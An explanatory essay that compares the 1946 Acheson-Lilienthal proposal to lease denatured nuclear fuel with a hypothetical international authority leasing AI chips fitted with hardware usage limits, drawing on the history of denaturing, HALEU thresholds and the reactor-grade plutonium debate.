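# Denatured fissile material and AI chips leased with built-in usage limits

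## What would the 1946 plan have leased, and what is the counterpart for AI chips?

Denaturing means mixing fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can power a bomb) with another isotope, a heavier or lighter variety of the same element. The mixture is harder to use in a bomb but still works in a reactor. In March 1946, five US government advisers proposed that an international body own every dangerous nuclear plant and lease denatured uranium and plutonium to nations as comparatively safe fuel. No government carried out the plan, and denaturing later proved less protective than the proposal suggested, especially for plutonium.

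Some researchers want to build limits into the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), so that a country could hold these chips but use them only for permitted work. An international body might one day sell or lease them. The history of denaturing is a reason to ask how much safety the built-in limits would provide.

### Uranium, plutonium and reactors

Isotopes of one element differ in mass but behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Their nuclei, however, behave quite differently. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. In a bomb, this reaction must multiply within about a millionth of a second, using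 fast neutrons, which have not been slowed down. Fissile material (called "fissionable" in the 1946 documents) is material that can sustain that fast reaction, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. It is slow and costly because the atoms being separated differ in mass by little more than one per cent. The wartime American enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous.

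A nuclear reactor runs the chain reaction at a steady rate. It produces heat, which can drive a generator, and neutrons, which are useful in research. It can also produce plutonium. Uranium-238 in the reactor absorbs neutrons and turns, in a few steps, into plutonium-239, which chemists can extract because it is a different element from uranium. The reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for the American bomb this way. A reactor containing uranium-238 makes plutonium even if its operators don't want it, so the planners of 1946 cared a good deal about what a reactor contained besides its fuel.

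### The plan of March 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee gave the detailed work to a board of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The board's physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The other three members, Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne, came from industry. Their report, soon known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, was dated 16 March 1946. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, calls Oppenheimer its primary author. Byrnes published it that month as the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), expressly as a basis for discussion and not as policy.

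The board thought a treaty that banned atomic weapons and relied on inspectors would fail, because nations would still mine uranium and run plants for peaceful ends, and inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* instead proposes that only an international body be allowed to mine uranium, so that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." Any mine run by someone else would then be a violation, and inspectors would only have to find it.

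The board called this body the Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and build and operate the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It would spread those plants among countries so that no nation would have to fear the ones on a rival's soil. It would also do research, even on atomic explosives, because the board believed that only the best-informed body could tell at what point atomic work became dangerous.

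*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* would have given the Authority only the dangerous activities, because the board thought a total monopoly "would be hard to live under". An activity counted as dangerous if it helped to solve one of the main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough fissile material of good quality, or turning that material into a weapon. Uranium mining was therefore dangerous, even though a mine alone cannot make a bomb, and so were enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives. Nations and private firms could have the rest: radioactive tracers for medicine and science, small reactors for research and for making radioactive materials, and, with more hesitation, power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts.

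The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, because power reactors under national control would burn fuel that only the Authority's plants could make. Those plants would also produce usable energy. The board expected them to generate about as much power as the safe reactors, so roughly half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

Under the 1946 plan, the uranium and thorium that the Authority mined and the fissile material that it produced would "remain the property of the Authority", which would "furnish on lease" denatured plutonium or uranium-235 to nations. It would sell only by-products of mining, such as vanadium and radium, and the modest supplies of uranium and thorium that commerce already used. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what these years can teach about governing AI, uses the less exact word "dispense"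 for how the Authority would supply the fuel.

Under the 1946 plan, a nation would submit its reactor design, receive a licence to build it, and take the denatured material that went into it on lease. The Authority would deal only with governments, not with private groups inside them. The terms of the licence and the lease would give its inspectors the right of entry.

Denaturing was one protection among several. Research reactors would have to stay below a set power level to limit them to making very little fissile material. Power reactors would have no room for added uranium or thorium, which neutrons would turn into more fissile material, and the board suggested filling out the structure with iron or lead that nobody could remove. The board was willing to call an installation safe if its material was both denatured and too little for a bomb, provided the installation did not itself make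 large quantities of bomb material. If the material was only denatured, or only too little for a bomb, the board wanted some supervision as well. Large power reactors met only the denaturing condition, so they would need supervision.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented an altered version, the Baruch Plan, under which no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Commission endorsed it that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from being adopted.

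### AI chips as a point of control

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with rules for computing with them. In training, the developer runs large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Both training and inference consist mostly of multiplication and addition, and are measured in FLOPs. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one such step on numbers that may have a fractional part.

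AI chips are processors that perform vast numbers of these steps at once. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, distinguishes these data-centre chips, designed for large AI workloads, from the graphics processors that gamers buy. The same chip can usually do both training and inference.

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second would take about 317 years to do that much computation, and ten thousand of them running without pause would take less than twelve days. Training at this scale therefore requires many chips working together, which a government can count.

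Ideas and data are hard to count because people can copy them so easily, whereas few firms can make advanced chips. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that a single company, ASML, makes the machines that etch AI chips, and that TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares AI chips to enriched uranium and plutonium, since a large language model cannot be made without the chips, just as a bomb cannot be made without one of those materials.

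AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* accepts that computing power is the closest thing AI has to a controllable ingredient, but denies that it is a true counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium. Nuclear history gives this doubt some support, because a material that seems scarce can turn out to be plentiful. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* chose uranium as the point of control on the ground that nothing else could yield fissile material on a useful scale, and in 1946 the ore seemed rare. By the 1950s, Summerscales notes, the ore had proved more abundant, and controlling the mines no longer looked workable. Chip-making could spread too. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls on hardware will not, by themselves, stop China from developing advanced AI.

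### A hypothetical chip authority

Suppose an international body, the chip authority, controlled the supply of AI chips and provided them to nations on conditions. Each chip would have a usage limit, a hardware restriction on how much it may compute, where, with which other chips, or for what purpose. A country might receive chips that can run finished models for its hospitals and tax offices but can't be linked in the thousands needed to train a leading model. The authority could sell the chips, but it would then have to rely on the usage limit and whatever agreement the buyer had signed. It could instead lease them and remain their owner, as the Atomic Development Authority would have done with its plutonium.

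No such authority exists in December 2026. Manufacturers sell AI chips commercially, and individual governments, especially the United States, use export rules to restrict where the chips can go. Companies already lease chips, but the arrangement that the law firm Pinsent Masons describes is a form of finance, which spares technology companies a large upfront payment.

Parts of the idea have advocates. CNAS (2024), another Washington institute, wants the US government to encourage industry research on security and governance features inside AI chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international AI agency backed by an agreement on chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, come closer to the mechanism itself, arguing that an international body "would eventually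 need to be created" to settle on a design that rival states trust, oversee production, and keep a register of chip factories, chips and data centres. This body would certify and track chips but not own them, and in that respect it would be more modest than the authority proposed in 1946.

Comparisons between AI chips and uranium are common, but nobody seems to have published the narrower comparison between a usage limit and a denaturant. Zaidi and Dafoe mention denaturing in a footnote but do not connect it with chips. The analogy still needs testing.

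| The 1946 plan | The hypothetical |
|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | Chip authority |
| Uranium-235 or plutonium, on lease | AI chips, on lease or by sale |
| Denaturant in the material | Usage limit in the chip |
| Running a research or power reactor | Permitted training and inference |
| Making a bomb | Forbidden training or use |
| Removing the denaturant, or designing a bomb that works in spite of it | Removing the limit, or doing the forbidden work within it |

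The analogy is loose in places. A chip is a machine, so it has more in common with a centrifuge that enriches uranium than with the uranium itself. A denaturant such as uranium-238 is also inert and needs no power supply, secret key or software, whereas a usage limit has to detect what the chip is doing and stop prohibited uses. This gives designers more options, but it also gives attackers more ways to defeat the limit. *Keep the Future Human* emphasizes the advantage for designers, arguing that AI chips are far more manageable than uranium because they can contain security mechanisms.

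Chips compare worst with uranium on inspection. An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a data centre, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes, holds no physical trace of whether its computing was permitted. This undercuts the best idea in the 1946 plan, which was to make the operation itself the offence, whatever the operator intended, because permitted and forbidden operations on a chip are the same multiplications. A chip authority could partly make up for this by watching the factories, since an unlicensed production line for AI chips would be as clear a warning as an unlicensed uranium mine.

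Leasing could not put usage limits on AI chips that buyers already have. In 1946 nobody was yet running a power reactor on denatured fuel, so the Authority could have set its terms before it supplied any. Data centres today are already full of AI chips without such limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty and an appendix on how to find these chips.

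## What did the 1946 report claim for denatured material?

The board of consultants made its case for denaturing in a chapter on "safe" and "dangerous" activities. The board considered an activity safe if it physically could not help anyone make atomic weapons, whatever its operators wanted, and if it needed little supervision. Work with radioactive tracers easily met this definition. Reactors were harder to make safe because they need fissile material, which a country could remove and use to build a bomb. The board proposed denaturing this material so that nations could still have reactors.

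### Two claims about denatured material

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* claims that uranium-235 and plutonium "can be denatured", after which they "do not readily lend themselves to the making of atomic explosives" but can still be used for peaceful purposes with "no essential loss" of effectiveness.

The board considered the material safer because, unless somebody removed the denaturant, it would be "unusable by any methods we now know for effective atomic explosives". It also doubted that anyone would find a new bomb design that worked with denatured material, and thought this "certainly not possible without a very major scientific and technical effort".

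Both claims were narrower than they may seem. The methods "we now know" were those of March 1946, eight months after the first nuclear test. Oppenheimer (1946) wrote in *Atomic Explosives*, an article for Chemical and Engineering News that May, that the bomb's designers knew when the war ended that they had "only scratched the surface" of their subject. The board's claim about "effective" explosives also did not rule out a bomb that went off with a fraction of the usual force. Such a bomb might be a failure by the standards of Los Alamos and still do terrible damage.

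The board also accepted that a country could remove the denaturant from either element, though this would take complex installations, smaller than those at Oak Ridge or Hanford, as well as a large effort and considerable scientific and engineering skill. It added that denatured material was unsuitable for bombs "as the art now stands", but that developments which did not seem impossible in principle might change this. That caveat is hard to reconcile with the board's confidence a paragraph earlier. The board did not specify whether it meant better bombs or easier ways of separating isotopes.

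The chapter omits many technical details, including which denaturants the Authority would use and in what proportion it would mix them. It also makes the same claim for uranium and plutonium, although later evidence showed that denaturing does not work equally well for both.

### The safety rule

The board's safety rule, which combined the quality of the material with its quantity, covers four cases:

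| | Too little for a bomb | Enough for a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| **Denatured** | Safe, if the installation does not itself make large quantities of bomb material | Perhaps safe, with supervision |
| **Not denatured** | Perhaps safe, with supervision | Dangerous |

The board also called an installation dangerous if it held large amounts of material that was "not necessarily denatured". So if it was unclear whether the material was denatured, the Authority was to treat the installation as dangerous.

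The two conditions protected against different kinds of cheating. A country could get around a limit on quantity by running many small reactors and pooling their fuel. The board considered this for research reactors and said that even the combined material from many of them would offer no practical way to make weapons, because it would still be denatured. A country could undo the denaturing by separating the isotopes, but the fuel of one small research reactor would yield too little for a bomb. To make a bomb, it would have to both pool fuel from many reactors and separate the isotopes.

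A large power reactor had no such second barrier, because it would hold enough material for weapons. A small number of AI chips with a usage limit is comparable to what the board called safe outright, while a data centre full of such chips is closer to the power reactor.

### Diverting the fuel of a power reactor

The board admitted that power reactors were "more marginal from the standpoint of safety" than tracers or research reactors. To defend its judgement, it listed what a country would have to do to turn a reactor's fuel into bombs. The country would have to shut down the reactor, then remove the fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments left by split nuclei, from the fissile material. Next it would have to separate the fissile material from the denaturant, which the board called "a fairly major technical undertaking". It would also need plants to make the weapons.

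These steps were difficult, and the board called them "spectacular". One reactor also held a limited amount of material. The board estimated that a country that diverted the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

That estimate is reasonable for a country that starts from nothing on the day it takes the fuel. But a government could build the separation and weapons plants first, while its reactor kept producing electricity under inspection, and take the fuel only when they were ready. Under the plan, any such plant outside the Authority would be a violation. The two or three years therefore depended on somebody finding a secret plant in time, which the board's chapter does not state explicitly.

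Denaturing made the fuel safer to hand over, but it did not make the plants that produced it any safer. At the board's ratio of about one dangerous kilowatt for each safe one, ten national reactors of 1,000,000 kilowatts each would imply another 10,000,000 kilowatts at the Authority's own plants. Some of those plants would be large reactors producing denatured plutonium, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggests elsewhere that these might be the most dangerous operations of all.

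The Authority would need a considerable stockpile of denatured material before the first safe power reactor could run. The board was prepared to call such reactors safe under supervision before anyone had worked out how to supervise them, and thought the delay fortunate because it would leave time to study supervision.

The 1946 report said that the boundary between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed", and that no control agency deserved confidence unless it was competent to keep re-examining the boundary. The board also asked how the Authority could take an activity back from nations if a discovery showed it to be dangerous after all. That would be awkward for power reactors, since whole cities might by then depend on them for electricity.

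### The statement of 9 April 1946

Public discussion of denaturing soon went further than the board's qualifications allowed. On 9 April, twelve days after publishing the report, the State Department (1946) issued a press release to explain what denaturing could and could not do. Major General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb, had called together leading scientists from the project to discuss denaturing. Twelve people signed the resulting statement: Luis Alvarez, Robert Bacher, Manson Benedict, Hans Bethe, Arthur Compton, Farrington Daniels, Oppenheimer, John Ruhoff, Glenn Seaborg, Frank Spedding, Charles Thomas and Walter Zinn.

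The twelve signatories were about as well qualified as any group in the world. Seaborg had helped to discover plutonium, Bethe had run the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos, and Benedict had headed the division that designed the gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium at Oak Ridge. All twelve still worked for the Manhattan Project, full-time or as consultants. Oppenheimer and Thomas had also helped write the report they were now explaining, as members of the board of consultants.

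The twelve wrote that the board had never proposed to rely on denaturing alone, and that a control system that did would not be safe. This was a fair account of the board's position. They also explained denaturing more plainly than the board had. The denaturant was an isotope of the explosive itself, so removing it would take plants of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller.

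The twelve estimated that building such plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take between one and three years. The board had estimated two or three years for a small number of bombs, so the lower end fell by a year even though the number of bombs went up. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because the board was describing the fuel of a single reactor, while the twelve did not specify where the material came from.

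The twelve also said that if separation plants already existed and were ready to run, only "some months" would pass before a country was producing bombs in significant numbers. Unless the world could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed, they warned, it should not count on denaturing for even a year's delay. A country that seized its leased fuel in January might have bombs by the summer if it had hidden a separation plant, whereas if it had none, its neighbours could probably count on the rest of the year. Since the denatured fuel would be the same in both cases, the length of the delay depended on how well inspectors had searched for hidden plants.

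The twelve also softened the claim that denatured material was unusable. They wrote that a denaturant's effect varied with the explosive, and that in some cases it would "not completely preclude making atomic weapons" but would make them much less effective. They did not identify those cases or say how much less effective the weapons would be. The effect on peaceful uses varied too, which cast some doubt on the board's assurance that reactors would lose nothing essential. Precise estimates would require more technical information and more experience with peaceful uses.

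The twelve still thought it "most probable" that denaturing would play a helpful part in the board's wider plan.

### Evidence that the public could not see

The twelve wrote that the public had misunderstood both what denaturing was and how much safety it offered because the government could not publish the technical facts. They had prepared other papers at the same meeting, but the government could release only their statement.

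Readers in April 1946 therefore could not check the claim. They did not know how much denaturant the Authority would add, how much it would weaken a bomb, or which fissile material caused the problem. The release instead included a short biography of each signatory, and together the biographies are longer than the scientists' statement. The board also could not explain why it wanted to keep thorium out of power reactors, because the government still classified the fact that neutrons turn thorium into fissile uranium-233.

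Secrecy about denaturing may have hindered foreign physicists less than the public. Time reported that only a handful of insiders knew how denaturing worked, but that scientists all over the world could guess. If so, the voters and legislators whom the board had to persuade were the people least able to judge the claim.

The magazine also made more of denaturing than the report had. It called the board's sentence on denaturing cryptic but described it as the "heart & soul" of the report. By the magazine's account, the whole plan depended on denaturing because the State Department proposed to distribute the "harmless" materials freely.

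Hardly any of this matches the plan. The report mainly proposed an international monopoly of dangerous activities, and nations would have received denatured fuel on lease, for licensed reactors that inspectors could enter. But the magazine's impression had some basis in the board's wording. The board had called some reactors safe, and had written that nations and private bodies could work in the safe fields "in a quite free manner". A reader could easily conclude from this that denatured material was harmless and would be freely distributed.

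The *Notes for Chapter Nine* of historian Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb* mention a briefing at which Oppenheimer's explanation of denaturing baffled members of Congress, who regretted that there was no simpler way to safeguard the peace.

### What Oppenheimer meant by it

Oppenheimer wrote his May article partly to correct the emphasis of the published report, from which the government had removed everything secret. He discussed separately the two elements that the board had treated together. He did not think anyone could make a bomb from natural uranium. He was not sure that even uranium considerably enriched in uranium-235 would explode, and he was fairly confident that a bomb made from it would be too ineffective to be worth the effort.

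Oppenheimer wrote that plutonium, by contrast, would be prohibitively expensive to make completely non-explosive, although one could "doctor" it into a relatively ineffective explosive that was difficult to use. The board's March report had called denatured plutonium unusable for effective explosives, but two months later the board's own physicist was telling chemists and engineers that it would still explode. Readers of the report could not have worked out this serious qualification, so the public's misunderstanding was partly the report's fault.

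Oppenheimer thought the protection denaturing gave also depended on who was trying to get around it. With suitable laws, it might keep a group of individuals from making weapons out of industrial material. It could slow down, and perhaps discourage, a nation with no atomic industry. For nations actively developing atomic energy, it would be "a most dangerous illusion" because it would deter them so little.

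The nations that leased fuel from the Authority would have fallen somewhere between the last two groups, with reactors and engineers who understood them, but no lawful enrichment plants. The Authority's monopoly on enrichment plants therefore mattered a great deal, and Oppenheimer gave denaturing only a small role beside it. Together with restrictions on the design and operation of reactors, denaturing would let nations run certain types themselves, still under international control. He expected this to work, but wrote that the board had "perhaps unhappily" summed up the idea in the word "denaturing". He did not explain why. Most readers would have known the word from denatured alcohol, which manufacturers make unfit to drink, and it may have led them to think the material was spoiled for good.

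### Denaturing at the United Nations

The American delegation kept denatured fuel in its proposal but claimed less for it. In *The Baruch Plan*, the speech that opened the UN negotiations on 14 June, Baruch (1946) offered nations denatured materials "under lease or other arrangement" for research reactors, for making tracers and, to some extent, for producing power. He added that these materials also needed safeguards, and that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. Like the board, he wanted the Authority to keep re-examining the line between dangerous and non-dangerous activities.

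Baruch relied more heavily on punishment. His list of offences included the illegal separation of material suitable for a bomb, which presumably covered removing the denaturant. He also warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's production plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. His warning was about plants rather than leased fuel, but the twelve scientists had raised the same problem of unnoticed preparations in April.

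The UN Atomic Energy Commission was even more cautious. Its reports of December 1946 and September 1947 allowed for nations to use denatured materials only if denaturing proved technically feasible. The negotiators argued little about this. The Soviet Union objected to international ownership and to the proposed inspections, and without those there would have been no Authority to supply the fuel.

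## Why did denaturing protect less than promised?

A country can get around denaturing by removing the denaturant or by designing a bomb that works with the denaturant still inside. Inspectors can look for the plant that removal requires, but the second route mainly requires knowledge of weapon design, which they can neither see nor take back.

The 1946 board expected that making a bomb from denatured uranium or plutonium would be hard, whether or not the denaturant was removed first. It was largely right that denatured uranium fuel is hard to use as it is, but it overestimated how visible a plant for removing the denaturant would be. Its most important mistake was about plutonium, which can be used in a bomb with the denaturant still in it.

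### Low-enriched uranium

Most power reactors today run on uranium that contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which acts as the denaturant. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) explain in Science that this fuel cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, no matter how much of it is collected or how the bomb is designed. The 1946 claim therefore holds for this fuel more strongly than the board stated it, since the board had ruled out only the methods known at the time.

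A country that wants a bomb from such fuel has to enrich it further, but the fuel is closer to weapons material than its percentage suggests. About one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, compared with one in 25 in 4 per cent fuel and one in five at 20 per cent, so most of the unwanted atoms are removed before the fuel leaves the factory. Enriching natural uranium to 4 per cent takes about two-thirds of the separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort, needed to reach weapons material of around 90 per cent. By 20 per cent, about nine-tenths of the work is done. The exact shares depend on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste.

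The planners of 1946 knew that removing the denaturant would take less work than building a second Oak Ridge, but they still pictured plants of that type, which pumped uranium gas repeatedly through porous barriers. According to Nuclear Policy 101's lecture notes, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, they reasoned that such a plant would take at least a year to build and nearly another year to produce its first gram of weapons-grade uranium, and that it would be impossible to hide.

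Gas centrifuges, which the Manhattan Project had tried and dropped, undermined this assumption. They separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and later became the standard way to enrich uranium. A centrifuge plant uses a small fraction of the electricity of the older kind and can fit in an ordinary industrial building or inside a mountain, as Iran's plant at Fordow does.

In his foreword to Jones's *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (2018), Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, says he thinks the agency would probably notice if a country suddenly took a large amount of spent fuel from its declared stores. He calls finding secret installations the agency's "Achilles heel", and it had to rely largely on intelligence from member states to find the one at Fordow. The delay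 that the twelve scientists of April 1946 expected from denaturing depended on ruling out secret plants, which became much harder with centrifuges.

A country may not need to hide its enrichment plant at first. The Atomic Development Authority would have owned every such plant, whereas today's rules allow nations to enrich uranium under inspection, according to Nuclear Policy 101. Most countries still don't enrich, and uranium-238 protects against weapons use only while few countries can remove it. Kemp and colleagues attribute much of the safety of ordinary fuel to the small number of countries that control enrichment.

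Low-enriched fuel also produces plutonium as it burns, so a country that receives safe uranium ends up with plutonium in its spent fuel, which is more troublesome than the uranium.

### Uranium just under 20 per cent

Most advanced reactor designs would use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), according to the National Academies' *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023). HALEU contains between 5 and 20 per cent uranium-235. At 20 per cent, governments begin to treat uranium as directly usable in weapons.

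Kemp and colleagues trace the 20 per cent line to 1954, when the United States was preparing to export research reactors and Los Alamos studied how useful their fuel would be in weapons. The US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched below 10 per cent was useless for weapons in any quantity. It allowed exports of uranium between 10 and 20 per cent only in small amounts, because a country with enough of it could use it in a weapon. This policy was close to the board's safety rule of 1946.

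American regulators later dropped the condition on quantity. After a study in the mid-1960s, the Commission exempted any amount of uranium enriched below 20 per cent from its domestic security rules. In 1979 its successor adopted 20 per cent as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium. The reasons are unclear because the details remain classified. The change did little harm while only research reactors used the material, because each held too little for a bomb. But some of the planned power reactors would hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms.

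Kemp and colleagues estimate that a country could make a practical weapon from HALEU enriched above about 12 per cent, without enriching it further. They want governments to limit power-reactor fuel to 10 or 12 per cent enrichment, or to guard large amounts of more highly enriched fuel as strictly as weapons material. They warn that if HALEU became a standard fuel without such restrictions, countries that used it would be "only days away from a bomb". They also call for a new review by experts from the weapons laboratories.

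The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, called that phrase inflammatory and unsupported. It argued that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for over 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, and that inspections, accounting and physical protection had worked. It also thought making a bomb from the fuel would be highly complex, and impossible for some fuel types. It objected to the United States changing an international threshold on its own, and questioned the value of rough estimates from unclassified formulas.

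The record of research reactors is weaker evidence than it looks, because those reactors mostly held small quantities and the dispute is about large ones. The Society's criticism of the estimates is stronger. Kemp and colleagues had to approximate values that come from classified weapons tests, and nobody without access to the secret data can determine how good the approximation is. Testimony from J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos for some 25 years, does support them. He told Congress in 1984 that such uranium was usable in weapons down to 10 per cent enrichment.

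In January 2025 Jill Hruby, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, replied in a letter to *Science*. In the letter, as published by the NNSA (2025), she neither accepted nor rejected the claim about weapons. She wrote that the agency had regularly evaluated the risks, mostly in classified work, and was completing plans to commission a report from the National Academies. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) presents this as a response to the *Science* article.

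No such report appears to have come out by December 2026, and the supply of HALEU is growing. In January 2026 the US government awarded $2.7 billion to three enrichment companies, partly for HALEU, the Exchange Monitor reports. The NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes how the agency dilutes surplus weapons uranium into HALEU for industry. This is denaturing in the literal sense of 1946, but specialists disagree about whether uranium diluted only to that level counts as denatured.

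A chip authority could repeat the regulators' mistake if it judged a usage limit safe for customers with few AI chips and did not reconsider that judgment as those customers got more.

### Plutonium-240 and the bomb that starts too early

Plutonium-240 builds up in any reactor that makes plutonium, and more accumulates the longer the fuel stays in. Governments that want weapons take the fuel out early, while power companies leave it in for years to get the most electricity from it. In the American classification, weapon-grade plutonium contains no more than 7 per cent plutonium-240. Reactor-grade plutonium, according to CCNR's *Reactor-Grade & Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives*, contains less than 80 per cent plutonium-239, and most of the remainder is plutonium-240 and other unwanted isotopes. Fuel-grade plutonium falls between the two.

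Nuclei of plutonium-240 sometimes split without any neutron striking them, and release neutrons. In a bomb, one of these neutrons can start the chain reaction too early, which weapon scientists call predetonation. The bomb blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has reacted, so the explosion is weaker than the designers intended.

In 1944, Los Alamos tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found so much plutonium-240 that it had to abandon the type of bomb it had planned. Jones sees this episode as the origin of the belief that plutonium could be denatured. It was an odd basis for confidence, because within a year, and before the board wrote its report, the same laboratory had designed and tested another type of bomb that worked with reactor-made plutonium.

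According to Nuclear Policy 101, some of the scientists who advised the board knew in 1946 that further improvements might overcome even larger amounts of plutonium-240. American tests proved such improvements in the late 1940s. The public learned little of this. The government did not officially disclose the wartime trouble with plutonium-240 until 1961, when it released the Manhattan Project's history of Los Alamos.

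Predetonation also reduces a bomb's yield without preventing a nuclear explosion. In 1994 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that a Nagasaki-type bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium would still yield at least one or a few kilotons. A kiloton equals the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. The board's 1946 wording had not ruled out such a weapon.

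### The 1962 test

Mark was among the first insiders to contradict the old belief in public. He warned in 1970 that people had "dangerously exaggerated" the notion that reactor-grade plutonium could not explode, or that a modest amount of plutonium-240 would make plutonium harmless. He could not disclose his evidence, which included a secret nuclear test.

In 1962 the United States tested a nuclear device in Nevada that used reactor-grade plutonium in place of the usual weapon-grade material. It declassified the fact of the test in July 1977 and released more details in 1994. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* describes the test as successful and gives the yield only as less than 20 kilotons. Britain had supplied the plutonium under a 1958 defence agreement. The department withheld the exact yield, the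 quantity of plutonium and its isotopic composition, saying these details could help countries that wanted a bomb.

The composition of the plutonium used in the test was not published, which started a long argument. In 2002 Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, put the share of plutonium-240 at only 12 per cent. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, has published a figure that implies 13 or 14 per cent. If either figure is right, the test used what Americans would now call fuel-grade plutonium, and nobody has publicly confirmed a test with the plutonium that a modern power station ordinarily produces.

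Jones argued in 2013, from indirect evidence, that the true share of plutonium-240 was between 20 and 23 per cent. Mark had said that the test used plutonium with the highest share of plutonium-240 available. The United States already had some plutonium with 15 per cent, so getting the material from Britain would make little sense if the British plutonium had only 12 per cent. The reasoning is persuasive, though it depends on Mark's recollection three decades later, and the official figure is still secret.

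The purpose of the test is also disputed. Rossin, an assistant secretary in the Department of Energy in the 1980s, maintains in *U.S. Policy on Spent Fuel Reprocessing* that it was meant to check physical measurements, not to find out whether reactor-grade plutonium would explode. The department itself says the test explored the feasibility of using the material as a nuclear explosive.

Neither dispute decides the larger question of whether a country can build weapons with reactor-grade plutonium. The department concluded that it can by combining the result of this one explosion with its records of other nuclear tests and its ability to predict how weapons perform. Outsiders cannot check those records, so they have to decide how far to trust a government that had kept quiet about the matter for fifteen years. But the admission was awkward for a country that sold reactors, and it is hard to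 see why officials would have invented it.

### Would any country choose reactor-grade plutonium?

Many people in the nuclear industry accept that reactor-grade plutonium can explode but doubt that anyone would bother making a bomb from it. A director of Tokyo Electric Power compared doing so to "building a plane with iron". Some government officials shared this belief. In 1993 a British minister, Lady Chalker, told the House of Lords that such plutonium was not suitable for weapons. Ten days later the Foreign Office withdrew the statement, explaining that she had been "improvising".

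Marsh and Stanford (2006), two physicists retired from Argonne National Laboratory, make the most careful case that the fear of reactor-grade plutonium is overblown. In their reading of Mark's calculations, a simple bomb made from it would probably yield between 100 tons and a kiloton or so. The material also gives off a lot of heat, which complicates the weapon, and they think a terrorist group could not cope with the engineering. They regard the 1962 test as a single data point and say it avoided the heat problem. They argue that a nation able to build something better would find it far simpler to make weapon-grade plutonium instead.

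Mark (1993), in *Explosive properties of reactor-grade plutonium*, considered both terrorists and "threshold states", countries close to having a bomb. According to Jones, Mark thought the plutonium's heat was easy to deal with. Marsh and Stanford dismiss his solution as hand-waving, at least for terrorists. Jones writes only about nations, because he considers terrorists' chances highly uncertain with any kind of plutonium. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to, since Marsh and Stanford mostly address fears about small groups, while the 1946 plan was about governments.

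Whether a government would make a bomb from reactor-grade plutonium depends on what else it could get. Jones agrees that anyone with a free choice would take weapon-grade plutonium. But a country without weapons could hardly build a reactor to make it today without facing enormous international pressure, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 before it had started up. Some countries already hold separated reactor-grade plutonium, officially for fuel, so their choice is between using that and having no bomb. Nations under the Atomic Development Authority would have been in the same position, because they would have leased denatured material while the Authority kept the material better suited to bombs.

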